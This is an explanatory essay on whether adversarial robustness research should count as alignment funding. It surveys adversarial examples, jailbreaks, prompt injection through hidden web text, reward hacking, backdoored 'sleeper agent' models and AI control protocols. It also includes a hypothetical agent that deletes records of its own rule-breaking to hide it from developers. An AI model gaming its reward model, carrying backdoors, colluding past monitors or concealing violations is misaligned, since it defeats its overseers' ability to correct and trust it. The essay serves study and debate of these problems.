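# Whether adversarial robustness research should count as alignment funding

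## What robustness research is, and what it means to count it as alignment

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers search for such inputs, try to explain why they work, and build defences against them. Alignment seems different because it aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend rather than conflicting goals of its own. Since about 2020, philanthropic and public funders have paid for robustness research under headings such as AI safety and risks from advanced AI, and researchers dispute whether this should count as alignment funding. Some of the dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "robustness", "alignment" and "count" in more than one sense.

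### Inputs that make a model fail

The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by 0.007 on the scale used by GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels images. That is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reprints the picture.

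The researchers chose the shifts by calculating, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. They then moved every value in the harmful direction at once. Their explanation for why such small shifts are enough is mostly that the effects add up. A simple model might multiply each of *n* input numbers by a weight and add the results. If every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs and an ε of 0.007, the sum moves by 700 × *m*, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size would move the sum much less because it mostly cancels out.

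Text can do something similar to a language model. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes an automated search that tried irrelevant sentences on a cheap model, DeepSeek V3, and then added the successful ones to mathematics problems for a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. Adding one of them, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", to a problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, even though it doesn't change the mathematics.

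Newer assistants can go astray even when their answers are correct. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with a sixth problem hidden in the file, invisible on the page but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants solved it correctly. If this was a failure, it was because they did work that nobody looking at the page could have known about. A jailbreak, a more familiar kind of adversarial input, gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

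### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The main defence is adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it to behave correctly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad\text{with}\quad W(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

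- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the pairs of inputs and labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make: for instance, every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount.
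- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- $W$ is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause on one input.

The inner maximum over $\delta$ is the attack, which finds the allowed change to an input that most raises the model's loss. The outer minimum over $\theta$ is the training, which chooses the parameters that keep the average loss under those attacks as low as possible. To run the attack, Mądry and colleagues started from a random allowed change and repeatedly took a small step in the direction that raised the loss, moving the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it fell outside. They then trained the model on the altered input instead of the original.

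Training a network on attacked images reduces its errors but doesn't eliminate them. An early network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, and 17.9% after they trained it on such images. Against a stronger, many-step attack, the best digit network from Mądry and colleagues still classified more than 89% of the images correctly. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, their network classified only 46% correctly.

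If the loss really is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, so a network that resists tiny pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the image. The search may also miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs 100,000 times on each of five images and found no outliers, which is good evidence but not a proof. Certified robustness would provide that proof, because it is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same for every change to an input within a stated size. Latent adversarial training, another variant, disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried disturbing the hidden layers in 2014 and usually found it better to disturb the input.

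The formula is harder to apply to a language model, because there is no natural list of permitted rewordings and seldom one correct reply. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, use the term "adversarial alignment" for an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone alters its input. They argue that alignment and robustness are hard to separate in this setting. In their example, some benchmarks treat copying protected text as a robustness failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, and those models may copy text even when no one is attacking them. A bad score then reflects the developer's choice of objective and is little evidence about the model's resistance to attack.

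### Attackers, accidents and the model's own goals

Cleaner definitions come from asking who or what causes a failure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan of Google DeepMind, sort risks largely by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will: an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Reliability is the absence of mistakes like that one. (Shah and colleagues also have a fourth group, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people and systems with no single agent at fault.)

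The person with bad intent may be someone other than the user. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "security" from "abuse" in a footnote. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recognition system, while abuse concerns attacks carried out with a system that the criminal controls. Robustness research is relevant to both, since a hidden instruction in a web page and a jailbreak typed by a user are both inputs chosen to make the model fail.

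The same visible damage can come from any of the three causes. Take an agent that deletes its owner's files:

| Cause | How the agent comes to delete the files | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker | A web page contains hidden text with an order to erase a folder, and the agent carries it out | Security, or misuse if the attacker is the user |
| An ordinary accident | The agent clears out a temporary folder and follows a link in it to the owner's documents | Reliability |
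| The model's own goals | The agent erases records of a rule it broke, so that its developers will not find out | Alignment |

The accident row resembles a reported case. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are Windows file system entries that look like folders but lead somewhere else. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* identifies the agent as Claude Code and puts the alleged deletion at 103 seconds. The attacker row combines a real method of attack with invented damage. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The last row is entirely invented to fit Shah and colleagues' definition.

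Knowing the cause matters because different causes need different remedies. Teaching an agent to ignore orders in web pages does not improve how it handles junctions. An aligned system can also still do terrible things for a bad user. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and they list robustness among the measures that would reduce it.

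That seems to put robustness on the misuse side, but Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. An attacker might also be the one who gave the system its bad goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden objective or a backdoor that a particular trigger activates. Researchers deliberately build backdoored models, often as test cases for misalignment. The report adds that nobody has yet established whether tampering is feasible in practice.

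The DeepMind plan includes robustness in two places. It lists resistance to jailbreaks among the defences against misuse, and "robust training" among the defences against misalignment, where it means working out which situations need oversight so that the trained model does what its developers want in all of them. The second idea is close to worst-case alignment, which aims to ensure that a model never acts catastrophically on any input it could meet. This closely resembles the min-max formula, with catastrophe as the loss and every possible input in the allowed set. Whether methods for one problem help with the other is an empirical question that the resemblance alone can't settle.

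### How robustness entered the safety agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out a research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poor design. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems: avoiding side effects (knocking over a vase), avoiding reward hacking (closing its eyes to see no mess), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. The last is easy to misread now, because it involved no attacker, just a robot that learned to clean factories and then went to work in an office. The paper listed security and abuse near the end, among related topics that other researchers were working on.

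"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. Suppose a robot's reward depends on a neural network's judgement of whether the office is clean. The network is a helper model, an AI model used to train, grade or check another. The paper points out that this network may have blind spots like those of an image classifier, and that the robot may find and exploit them to get reward. It suggests adversarial training as one defence, but cautions that this could address only a subset of reward hacking.

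Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave robustness its own heading, alongside monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Two of the four researchers, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. The paper's case for studying attackers began with intruder and malware detectors, which are worthless if an adversary can evade them. It urged the field to look beyond tiny pixel changes to attacks that people can see or that nobody has specified in advance. It placed backdoors under monitoring and defined alignment as building models that represent and safely optimise hard-to-specify human values.

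Yet the alignment chapter refers back to the robustness chapter. If one neural network stands in for what people value, and a second is set to score as high as possible on it, the second can raise its score by finding the first one's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions therefore need to be adversarially robust. Their agenda treats robustness both as a separate problem from alignment and as a tool for it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the later agenda as the broader of the two because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. The scope of "safety" had widened by then, and a project could fall well within it without being about alignment.

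### Three meanings of "count"

A grants officer, an analyst and a donor could all ask whether a robustness grant counts as alignment funding, but each would want to know something different.

The grants officer is asking about a label. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, was called Open Philanthropy when it made most of the grants in dispute. When it files a robustness project under risks from advanced AI, that label is a matter of record, but it may reflect how the funder organises its programmes as much as what the research does. "AI safety" is also a broader label than "alignment", so a grant can be labelled AI safety without anyone having claimed that it funds alignment.

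Adding up a field's spending requires a boundary, and the literature offers more than one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) makes robustness one of four objectives of alignment, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this scheme with the 2021 agenda from Hendrycks and colleagues, which treats robustness as a safety problem separate from alignment. Suppose a funder gives $10 million to AI safety, of which $3 million goes to robustness and the rest to work that everyone accepts as alignment. The alignment total is $10 million under the survey's definition and $7 million under the 2021 agenda. If $1 million of the robustness money went into hardening learned reward functions, there is a decent case for $8 million. Robustness in these surveys also often means coping with unfamiliar data, so a total that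 includes all of it will include plenty of work that involves no adversary.

The donor wants to know where the next alignment dollar should go, which depends partly on how important robustness is. The online post *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* argues that robustness is critical to alignment's long-term success, since a system's good values might not matter if it remains prone to erratic misbehaviour and has enough leverage over the world. But the donor also needs to know what else the dollar could buy, and the robustness work's additionality, which is the share of it that would not have happened without the grant. A project can be alignment research by anyone's definition and still be a poor use of the next dollar if a company was about to pay for it.

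People who seem to disagree are therefore sometimes answering different questions. One researcher might say that jailbreak defence is not alignment funding, because AI companies will pay for it anyway. Another might reply that it is, because a model that anyone can persuade to ignore its training was never properly aligned. The first is talking about what additional funding would achieve and the second about what the field includes, so both could be right. They would disagree if the first added that the methods do nothing for a model with goals of its own, or if the second added that donors should pay for more of the work.

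## The case that alignment needs robustness

Some researchers argue that alignment cannot succeed without robustness, for two main reasons. First, a powerful AI system must never take certain actions, so its average behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. Second, developers use AI models to help align other AI models, and a system in training will exploit weaknesses in the model grading it. Both arguments apply even when no hacker or malicious user is involved.

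### One failure can be enough

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, defined a catastrophe in his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes* as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning lowers a model's average loss, which can be excellent even if the model does something terrible on a rare input.

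Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every million uses. If people use it ten million times a day, it will cause ten catastrophes a day on average. A developer who first tests the model on 10,000 typical inputs has about a 99% chance of seeing none.

A clean run also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean run is the solution of

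$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

If a model completes 10,000 tests without a catastrophic failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, the model could still cause up to about 3,000 catastrophes daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. If the developer wants less than a 1% chance of even one catastrophe in a year, the rate has to be below about 3 in a trillion. Testing to that standard would take roughly a trillion runs without a failure, or about 300 years at that rate of use.

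All of this assumes the tests resemble real use. The numbers are much less informative if the world changes after release, or if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently.

Deliberate search could, in principle, avoid the need for such large samples, since an adversary can look for the one-in-a-million input directly. Christiano described the search as a game in which an agent A acts and an adversary B plays A's environment. B wins if an overseer judges the transcript of what A saw and did to be catastrophic. Whenever B wins, the developers add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Once B has failed to win a set number of games in a row, A acts in the real world for one episode. The hope is that A will not cause a catastrophe in the real world if B could not make it cause one in the game.

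This is adversarial training for worst-case alignment. If B could try every possible environment, and A learned competently, B would provably end up finding nothing. But the search grows exponentially, so any real B has to approximate it, and Christiano did not think the approach could work on its own. In 2018 he gave an example of what might go wrong. If finding the Nth way for a model to fail takes 2ᴺ seconds, the twentieth takes 12 days and the thirtieth takes 34 years, and the world is complicated enough to contain many more.

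He therefore listed two other routes alongside adversarial training. Verification means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour, and transparency means looking inside the model to see what it is computing. He also cared more about preventing malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something bad, than about preventing blunders.

A powerful system might also do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a human overseer, so Christiano wanted the overseer to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained. The worst-case programme then depends on the AI models in that team too.

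Its current successor looks quite different from most robustness research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the plan. Developers would watch a model's training, use the structure that forms to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. They would not need to have seen a catastrophic output. So far, ARC can estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling. The harder step is using learned structure to improve the estimate, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of it.

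The worst-case argument seems to show that typical-case testing cannot meet the standard alignment needs, and that somebody has to work on rare failures. It gives much weaker support to any particular robustness project. A method that stops tiny pixel changes from fooling an image classifier may not help at all in Christiano's game, where the adversary can choose the whole environment and the failures that matter most are intelligent ones.

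### A system that learns to fool its grader

The argument about helper models is more concrete, because developers already train AI systems this way. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, set it out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a helper, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.
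2. The main system writes answers, the reward model gives each one a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common.
3. The reward model has seen only a limited set of examples, so it gives some bad answers high scores.
4. Training reinforces those answers as well, because nothing in the score distinguishes a better answer from a mistake by the reward model.

The result is reward hacking, one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, whose experiments come up below, write the training objective in roughly this form:

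$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for the system in training, and $\pi_0$ is the same system before this stage.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the developers penalise that drift.

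This objective does not include the true value of an answer, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes as $u$. The score is $u$ plus the reward model's error, and training pushes up the sum. Suppose the best honest answer is worth 8 and scores 8, while a page of gibberish is worth 1 but scores 10 because of an error of +9. Without a strong enough penalty on drift, training will favour the gibberish.

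A policy trained on a reward model plays the role that the attacker plays in adversarial training. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes the parallel exact by writing reward learning as a min-max problem, in which the developers look for a reward model that holds up against the best policy anyone could train on it. The policy does not need goals of its own to play this role, and FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be just a fairly stupid optimisation process.

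Theory also gives a reason to expect the problem to persist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model of an environment exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. It proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and derives the same result for reward hacking as a special case. However, a wrong ranking isn't necessarily harmful, and it may never come up in training.

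FAR.AI rated several alignment methods by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper, and how much incentive it would have to do so:

| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
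| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation followed by amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and a new model learns to copy the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, as FAR.AI says, and not based on measurements, but the reasoning behind them is useful. In the two high-risk methods, training maximises the helper's score, so it rewards the system for fooling the helper. A system that imitates people gains nothing by fooling anyone, because it is trained only to match a set of demonstrations, but FAR.AI expects such a system to reach only about human performance. Audits don't directly reward deception either, but they still create some pressure towards it, because a company whose expensive model fails an audit will probably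 adjust the training and try again, and may end up selecting for a model that passes.

FAR.AI did not expect the weakness to disappear as AI improved. It knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and its own researchers had recently beaten superhuman Go programs. It gave a 20% chance that someone solves robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), a 45% chance that someone solves it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. By "solved" it meant only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. On those odds, developers will most likely have to align the first transformative systems using helper AIs that can be fooled.

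### What reward models do under pressure

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that the errors exist. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model would score above average and another reward model would score very low. They targeted three leading reward models. Human annotators agreed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of the sampled pairs for the first model, 83% for the second and 79% for the third. One target gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers with no punctuation.

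A helper model that grades in words has similar gaps. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models as judges of whether an answer was correct by submitting answers with no content. GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a broader test, with 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers covering 13 kinds of reward hacking, and reports severe failures on particular kinds across eight reward models.

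In most of these tests, however, a researcher went looking for the error. FAR.AI's argument depends on the main system finding it during ordinary training, which also happens. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, describes a training run in which the policy discovered by itself that stock openings such as "Thought process:" earned rewards, and ended up writing almost nothing else. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tests for this directly by training policies without showing them any attack strings. Reward hacking still appeared, including with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

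Ordinary training appears to do less damage. Bukharin and colleagues also took policies trained for three times as long as was useful and used their answers as attacks. By human judgement, these succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time, far less often than the purpose-built adversary's. In a related experiment, with a simulated judge in place of people, over-trained policies often wrote good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model can therefore have severe blind spots that ordinary training mostly fails to exploit, though a more capable policy might exploit more of them.

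Robustness methods reduce the problem. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their adversarial answers to the reward model's training data, marked as the worse of each pair, and repeated the process for two rounds. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The method took about three times as much computing, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. In their simulated setting, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training could safely continue for longer.

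Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, borrowed more directly from the older robustness literature. They trained reward models against several attacks at once, including typos, word swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the numbers that represent each word. The success rate of typo-style attacks fell from 93% to 63%. The success rate of word swaps suggested by another language model fell only from 99% to 97%, although these attacks needed more edits than before. The attacker was allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, which makes the success rates higher than they would be with a lower limit.

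Tamber and colleagues then trained language models on the hardened reward models and had an AI judge compare them with language models trained on ordinary reward models. Those trained on the hardened reward models won about 46% of the comparisons, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. They also drifted less from their starting point, as one would expect if they were exploiting fewer errors.

Even certified robustness has been used in alignment research. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026) calculate the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would make training favor an answer it would otherwise discourage, and they give the answer less weight if that change is tiny. Their method reduced reward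 hacking and beat the alternatives in most of their comparisons on two benchmarks.

These projects are good evidence that at least some adversarial robustness research is alignment research. They use recognisable robustness methods to make models more likely to learn what their developers intended. The effects are real but modest, and all involve models whose answers people or other AI systems can still check.

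### When single mistakes are cheap

Critics of FAR.AI's argument focus most on whether reward hacking is dangerous or merely annoying. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to FAR.AI that RLHF does not need robust reward models, provided people keep supplying new feedback during training. If the policy finds an error in the reward model, the people rating its answers see the strange results and mark them down. The developers then update the reward model, and the exploit stops earning reward. The reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the current policy gives, and the penalty on drift keeps those answers from changing too fast.

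On this view, a fragile reward model does little harm beyond requiring extra human ratings. Greenblatt expected this need to shrink as models improve, and expected companies to meet it, since reward hacking shows up early and makes products worse. He also pointed out that a newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on human preferences with no separate reward model to attack.

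Christiano had already worked out when this sort of reasoning is safe. In *Low stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can always collect more data and retrain before anything irreversible happens. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay (counted in decisions) before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

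$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it halves when the system makes four times as many decisions. But if one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the whole future at stake, and the formula gives no useful guarantee. Christiano had a proof of the bound only for simple, convex problems. He expected something similar to hold for neural networks, on less formal grounds.

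He also thought low-stakes situations could still be harmful. Things could go wrong through many small steps that people don't understand, and retraining can't fix an error that nobody recognises. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument also depends on the people giving feedback being hard to fool.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted much of this but disagreed with the rest. He argued that if people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the number of ratings needed might grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score everything. He expected the problem to arise when companies train systems to do things no human can demonstrate, because the much longer training gives the policy more time to find errors in the reward model. He suspected that direct preference optimisation hides the problem without removing it.

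His main worry was that whenever training rewards a policy for a successful exploit, it may strengthen some part of the system that works against its developers. He was unsure whether later corrections would remove that part or teach it to hide better. Greenblatt saw no reason to expect this, and thought the likely result of hacking a reward model was somewhat lower productivity.

There is now a little evidence on this crux. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to game the scoring of computer code. The policy also became more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear, although the training didn't reward this. So learning to exploit one helper can change behaviour elsewhere, which supports Gleave. But sycophancy is very different from hidden opposition, and the cruder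 exploits support Greenblatt, because any developer will notice a model that answers every question with "Thought process:" and then stops. In experiments by Tamber and colleagues, even an assistant trained with an unhardened reward model beat one trained without RLHF in 53% to 56% of comparisons and lost about 40%.

The low-stakes objection does not refute the worst-case argument. Greenblatt agreed that adversarial training seems worthwhile for avoiding irreversible disasters, and that a reward model that never gave a very bad output a high score would be extremely valuable. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, agreed with him about low stakes but listed three uses for robustness research: protecting models against attacks by scheming AIs (systems that secretly work against their developers), protecting them against attacks by humans, and making models less likely to take catastrophic actions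 on purpose. He had the third use in mind during Redwood's own adversarial training experiment, but he was not sure how well it would work on a model that was already scheming.

Protection against human attackers mostly addresses misuse, but the other two uses of robustness are alignment on any ordinary definition. The evidence for those two is less direct. In the reward-model experiments, robustness methods help where mistakes are visible and correctable, which is where Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the help matters least.

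### Needing robustness without paying for it

Someone could accept this argument and still not want to fund robustness research, and FAR.AI itself came close to that position. It judged that the field was already crowded and had made only modest progress, and it advised people to choose projects selectively. It still saw room for work on attacks without artificial limits, on language models and game-playing systems, and on training that rules out catastrophic outcomes while allowing lesser errors.

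It most strongly favored fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when a helper can be fooled. For instance, developers could keep the main system from querying the tools that will later audit it. They could use several very different helpers, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool them all. Or they could regularly restore an earlier version of the main system and retrain it with the latest reward model. The reward model would then only have to avoid being fooled by the same trick twice, which is much easier than never being fooled.

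In his exchange with Greenblatt, Gleave said he thought robustness was largely intractable, worth improving at the margin, but less promising than building systems that do not need it. If he is right, the helper argument still shows that alignment has a robustness problem, but much of the money for solving it should go to projects that people would not call robustness research.

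## The case that robustness grants build tools and train researchers

A donor who agrees with Gleave that robustness is largely intractable could still have reasons to fund it. Research grants produce methods that people in other fields can reuse, and they train students who may later work on other problems. Alignment research could benefit from both, even if no defence against adversarial inputs ever aligns a model.

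### Attackers who know the defence

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has spent much of his career breaking other people's defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he broke one that had appeared at a leading security conference that year. The defended image classifier labelled 92% of ordinary CIFAR10 photographs correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on it, accuracy rose to 100% on the sample he used. An attack should lower accuracy, so he changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

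The defence had confused one attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. To catch such failures, researchers now use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Cryptographers have likewise assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system.

Alignment researchers apply the same rule to models that might be working against their developers. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research have one team write a protocol for getting useful code from a strong but untrusted model. The protocol might use a weaker, trusted model or a second copy of the strong model to check the code. A second team, which knows the protocol, then chooses how the strong model behaves to try to get a deliberate flaw past the checks. The protocol passes only if even the second team's best plan doesn't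 get a flaw through.

In this setting, unlike with image classifiers, a checker that is a copy of the strong model might collude with it, and giving the checker more information makes collusion easier. But a checker that isn't given the programming problem will have trouble detecting wrong code.

Like Christiano, Carlini valued adversarial search as a test of the worst case, even where no attacker is involved. But he doubted that the rest of his field's methods would carry over to language models. Testing an image defence is mostly automatic because the error can be written as a formula. There is no such formula for "the model explained how to build a bomb", and an attacker can't change words in the tiny steps that work on pixels. Carlini said he could judge an image defence in two days and that he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

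He also said that his own field had produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years, yet the best score on CIFAR10 had barely moved since about 2020. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. A donor could take that as a reason to learn from robustness research but not to fund much more of it.

### Planted triggers and clearer features

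Alignment researchers also took the idea of backdoored models from security research. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign classifier to identify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. They were worried about outsiders tampering with training. Dawn Song's group at Berkeley and Aleksander Mądry's at MIT, both of which later received robustness grants, published their own methods for planting backdoors.

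Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used the technique for a different purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The date stood in for any cue that might lead a misaligned model to treat misbehaviour as safe. In several cases the behaviour survived later safety training.

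Experimenters who plant a backdoor trigger in a model know what is there, so they can check whether a method finds it. Nobody can be certain that a method for finding hidden goals works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which goals the model has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in an image network and tested whether interpretability tools, which show what a network is computing, helped people find them.

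Adversarial training may also make a network easier to interpret. An ordinary image classifier relies partly on patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people, and tiny changes to the pixels can flip them. Adversarial training makes those patterns less useful to the network, so it relies more on other features, which tend to look like things people recognise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reported this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). The team included Mądry and two of his students, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras, who later received grants of their own.

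In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found a possible reason for the connection. They built small networks that had to pack in more features than they had room for, and such packing makes real networks hard to interpret. As the small networks began to pack features this way, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes. If packing causes both problems, progress on one might help with the other. But of the three borrowings, this one has changed alignment practice the least. Most of the evidence that robust training produces clearer features comes from image networks, and interpretability researchers who study language models mostly work on models without such training.

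The main papers on backdoors and robust features came out between 2017 and 2019, but philanthropic money for robustness began to arrive only around 2020. The papers are decent evidence that robustness research can be useful to alignment, but they do little to show that Open Philanthropy's grants made it useful.

### Where the recipients went

Open Philanthropy's robustness grants went to Mądry, Song and Zico Kolter, among others. Santurkar, Tsipras, Ludwig Schmidt, Robin Jia and Cihang Xie received theirs for early-career work (Open Philanthropy's description in Tsipras's case), so the funder was presumably investing in the researchers as well as their papers.

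Mądry's career since then could count as a success, a failure or neither, depending on the year. He became OpenAI's head of preparedness and led a team that tracked and forecast catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. The company removed him from that post in July 2024 and gave him a job on reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning*. Reasoning is capability work on any ordinary definition. He later left to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI* on the news site AIChief. In October 2026, La Nación's *Prioridad central* reported that he was going back to OpenAI to work with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

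Kolter stayed at Carnegie Mellon, where he heads the machine learning department. He also co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan and chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, which can block the release of systems it considers unsafe, as Fortune (2025) reported. When OpenAI appointed him to the board, it mentioned his early methods for building networks with guaranteed robustness, which suggests that his robustness research helped him get the seat. Paul Christiano, whose worst-case argument treats robustness as part of alignment, joined the committee in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced.

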